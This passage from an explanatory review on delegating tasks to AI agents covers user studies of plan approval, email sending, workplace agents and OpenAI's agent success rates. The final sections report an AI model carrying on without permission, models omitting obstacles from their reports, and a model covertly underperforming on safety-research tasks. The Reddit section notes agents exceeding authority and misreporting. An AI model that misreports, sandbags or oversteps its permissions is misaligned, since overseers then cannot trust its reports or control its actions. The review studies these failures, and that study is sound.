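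Two participants asked agents to check the work. Both handed in complete notebooks, but neither found the leakage. People also missed errors in a second exercise, which didn't involve AI. Participants reviewed a flawed analysis of how employees used a piece of software, and 70% noticed that it left out everyone who didn't use the software. Nobody noticed that a paragraph interpreted a correlation of −0.005, which is practically zero, as a negative relationship. Readers have to compare the text with the number to find that mistake, and they have little reason to do so when the text is fluent.

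The study covered 20 people from one company, doing one task with one agent, so it can suggest explanations but not confirm them, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. Participants chose how much to delegate, so some may have delegated because they didn't understand the task. The time limit probably also made it harder to both finish the task and understand it. With a few days, the careful participants might have done both.

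### Approving a plan that looks right

An agent can show its plan before it starts, so the user may catch a mistake early. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six simulated errands. The agent wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each step into an action. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both and some could do neither. After seeing the plan, all participants said whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome.

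The table shows the results for the 63 people who could not change anything. The trust figures for flawed plans are calculated from the published calibration rates.

| Errand | Experts' view of the plan | People who trusted the plan | Runs with a correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
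| Set alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of participants trusted the flawed plans and 87% trusted the sound ones, so their trust hardly depended on whether a plan was sound. He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated if it matched the experts' view of the plan, which is an odd standard because the participants were asked about the outcome. Someone who trusted the plan for Japan counted as well calibrated, even though the agent usually then chose an itinerary that didn't fit the request. Participants also did poorly when judged by outcomes, since 89% trusted a currency plan that never worked.

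That plan failed because it put two transactions into one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it skipped one of them. A tutorial had explained this limit, but the plan still made sense as a description of the errand. People could see the flaw only if they read the plan as instructions for this particular agent.

Letting people edit the plan did not improve their calibration, which stayed at about 50% on average in every group. It raised the success rate for the currency errand from zero to between 10% and 13%, but people also made some good plans worse. When they edited the plan for the alarms and then let the agent run, the success rate fell from 95% to 75%. Editing also increased their workload and lowered their confidence in the plan.

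Approving the actions one at a time worked somewhat better, raising the success rate for the trip to Japan from 6% to 23%, but most people still let the wrong itinerary through. Overall, people who could both edit the plan and supervise the actions got 56% of the errands right, compared with 54% for people who could do neither.

He and colleagues suggest showing, beside each step of the plan, the action the agent expects to take. In the currency errand, the user would then see one transaction where they had asked for two. This gives people something specific to compare, as the messages about the commander's intent did for the students choosing between plans for unmanned vehicles.

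The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is very old, and a current agent is unlikely to fail in these ways. But current agents write better plans, so the remaining flaws may be harder to see.

### An email nobody had read

Sometimes an agent completes a task competently and the user still wishes it hadn't. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, call this delegation regret. They had 20 computer science students do five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a person's own computer and can read files, run commands and send messages. The students rated each task from 1 to 5.

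| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that coursework is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. Checking the coursework had higher stakes, since a mistake could mean handing in the wrong version, but for that task the agent only named a file, which the student could check before acting.

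The task was to draft *and send* an email, and one student acknowledged having asked for exactly that. Pochampally and colleagues say that the agent went beyond what the students would have authorised, but it had followed its instructions. The students discovered afterwards that they had given it more authority than they wanted. This is still a problem for designers, because people giving an instruction don't always picture the moment when the agent acts on it.

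The evidence for regret has some weaknesses. The researchers inferred it from written comments, many of them answers to a question about the most confusing or risky part of each task, which invites complaints. The email also got the lowest success rating, so its quality may explain some of the lost trust. Only this task involved an action that was both irreversible and visible to someone else, so the results don't show which mattered more. Researchers could test this by having an agent permanently delete a private file, or send an email that the user can recall for a minute.

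Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults for *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* and found that they were more willing to let an agent handle communication and travel than matters of physical or mental health. This seems to conflict with the students' reaction to the email. But in written answers, respondents often wanted the agent to do most of the work and a person to keep the final say, so someone may let an agent write all their emails and still want to decide whether to send them.

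### When an agent should ask

An agent that asked about everything would save its user little time. A simple rule is to ask when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the user would object, *L* is the harm from acting against the user's wishes, and *c* is the burden of asking.

Suppose that reading a request takes 20 seconds and the user would object 2% of the time. If a bad email takes an hour to fix, the expected loss from not asking is 72 seconds, so the agent should ask. Repeating a bad file search takes only a minute, so the expected loss is about one second and the agent should search without asking. The user is equally likely to object in both cases, but the loss *L* depends on whether the user can undo the action.

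The rule assumes that people read the requests. If 98 out of 100 are fine to approve, users may learn to approve them all without looking, just as plant operators learn to ignore an alarm that is nearly always false. Users are more likely to consider each request properly if the agent asks less often, and only before actions that are hard to undo.

### Failures that users report

Unwanted actions are only one kind of delegation failure. For *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and sorted the failures people described into 23 types. They included cases where the agent handled the job in a way the user didn't expect, but not cases where it lacked the skill. Agents exceeded the authority they had been given, misreported what they had done, or ran for a long time without getting anywhere.

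These cases differ in what the user doesn't know: what the agent is about to do, what it has already done, or whether it is making progress. Previewing an email before the agent sends it shows the user what the agent is about to do, but doesn't help if the agent later gives a false report of what it did.

The researchers' software found a failure in 4,367 of the posts, or about 2.7%. This percentage doesn't measure how often agents fail, because people post about agents for many reasons, and the researchers set the software to avoid false positives even if it missed some failures. The communities also consist mostly of programmers and enthusiasts.

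In a follow-up study about specific failures, 73 experienced users thought the most severe ones were also the hardest to notice. People who had experienced a failure considered it easier to notice than people who had only imagined it, perhaps because experience teaches people what to look for. But people can report only the failures they noticed, so some who said they had never experienced a failure may have had one without knowing. Leaks of sensitive information, which the fewest participants reported, may also have gone unnoticed.

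### Giving an agent more power gradually

Some workplace teams have given agents limited authority at first, as employers usually do with new colleagues. For *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people at a large technology company whose teams had an agent in their group chats and shared documents. More than 20 teams used it over five months. It could file bug reports, schedule meetings and join conversations without being asked.

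Giving the agent broad access from the start caused problems. It tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bug reports. It also gave colleagues a link to a poster that its maker wasn't ready to show. The file was in the team's folder, so the agent had permission to open it, but the agent didn't take into account that the maker might not want it shared. The maker also said that once the agent had responded to a request for help in the chat, colleagues stopped answering because they assumed that someone was dealing with it.

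One participant said of the agent, "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space." Some teams set their own limits on the agent. One treated it as a new hire and gave it low-stakes jobs in the team's own chat, where people could correct its mistakes. Another used it only in contained, low-stakes settings. A participant proposed that an agent should show it can do what people ask before it acts on its own initiative. After a bad start, apologies may not win users back. One person learned early on not to trust the agent and began ignoring it.

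Qadri and colleagues recommend that designers build in this kind of gradual release. Their interviews are good evidence of how cautious teams begin, but they include little about teams that later widened the agent's permissions, or whether doing so worked. Some of the paper's authors also built the agent, though they didn't have access to the raw interviews.

Participants found that this agent was excellent at some things and very bad at others. It could track down an obscure bug and then misread a joke. Gradual trust works with junior colleagues because someone who does easy jobs well can usually manage slightly harder ones, but this agent's success at debugging gave a team no reason to let it message executives. A team would do better to grant permission for one kind of action at a time, much as the trivia players muted an agent's buzzer but kept using its bonus answers.

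A team also needs a fairly long record before it removes a check. An agent that gets one email in ten wrong would still write 30 in a row without a mistake about 4% of the time (0.9^30). A record of 30 correct emails is therefore strong evidence against an error rate that high, but not against a rate of one in 20 or 30. That may be good enough for searching files, but probably not for writing to customers unsupervised. The record may also lose its value when the developer updates the model.

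### From 79% to 25% in the same laboratory

OpenAI's researchers use agents all day, but the agents are much better at some tasks than others. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents working alone succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. They succeeded at 35% of tasks that involved launching those runs and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds figures for broader categories, including 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure.

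These success rates vary too much between jobs for a researcher to decide whether to trust the agent in general. Suppose that each job would take a person three hours, that checking the agent's work takes one hour, and that the person does the job from scratch if the agent fails. If the agent's success rate is *p*, delegating takes an average of 1 + 3(1 − *p*) hours of the person's time, so it saves time only if *p* is above one-third. Delegating the monitoring of a run would take 1.6 hours instead of three. Delegating a launch would take 2.95 hours, which saves only three minutes, and delegating serving code would take 3.25 hours, which is longer than doing it by hand.

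This assumes that an hour of checking finds every failure. Evidence from Ma and colleagues' participants suggests that it doesn't, and TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can need substantial correction. If the check misses a failure, delegating seems faster than it is.

The rates also depend on which tasks people delegate. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. But Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they have learned what agents do well, part of the rise comes from choosing tasks better, and people without that experience can expect a lower rate.

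Even these experienced users sometimes intervene before an agent finishes. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A user who checks in partway through can stop an agent before it builds hours of work on a mistake.

### Asking the agent how it will do

An agent could help by estimating its chance of success before it starts, as some of the robots described earlier did. Those robots simulated the task many times, which a language-model agent usually can't do for work in an office or a codebase. An agent that doesn't realise a dataset lacks a crucial column will probably also leave the problem out of its forecast, like a robot with a crater missing from its model.

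The three success rates from OpenAI show how useful a good forecast would be. Suppose a researcher has equal numbers of the three kinds of job, with the same costs as before. An agent that forecast the average success rate, 46%, for every job would be perfectly calibrated overall, but its forecasts wouldn't help the researcher decide which jobs to delegate.

| What the researcher delegates | Average hours of the researcher's time per job |
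|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.00 |
| Everything | 2.61 |
| Monitoring and launching, but not serving code | 2.53 |
| Only the jobs the agent will complete, whatever their kind | 2.07 |

Compared with delegating everything, knowing which kinds of work suit the agent saves five minutes per job, while knowing which individual jobs it will complete saves more than half an hour. No real forecast will be perfect, but this difference is a reason to test how well agents forecast individual jobs, not just whether their forecasts are about right on average. A test should record the forecast before the agent starts, and someone other than the agent should judge the result.

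Agents' accounts of their own work can be unreliable. The Digital Trends article *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI shelved a model that was better at completing complex tasks but less reliable when explaining what it had done. The model could also carry on without asking permission and use outside services when that was unsafe. Thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that two models it did release were more likely than their predecessor to omit known obstacles from their reports. A user who reads such a report will think the job went more smoothly than it did. Developers who score an agent's forecasts against its own reports will also overrate the forecasts.

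A record of past success can also mislead users if an agent doesn't always try its best. OpenAI found that one model completed about 10% of the graded items when matched coding tasks were presented as safety research and about 16% when they were presented as work on AI capabilities (quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*). The model didn't disclose that it was doing worse. Users therefore need evidence of an agent's integrity as well as its ability.

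Users can protect themselves to some extent by asking for evidence they can check without relying on the agent's account. For the employee model, they could ask to see the data used to define a leaver listed next to the data used to predict one. A manager with no training in statistics could see that the same items appear in both lists, but would still need to know that the overlap matters. The novices lacked that kind of knowledge, and four of the experts failed to apply it.
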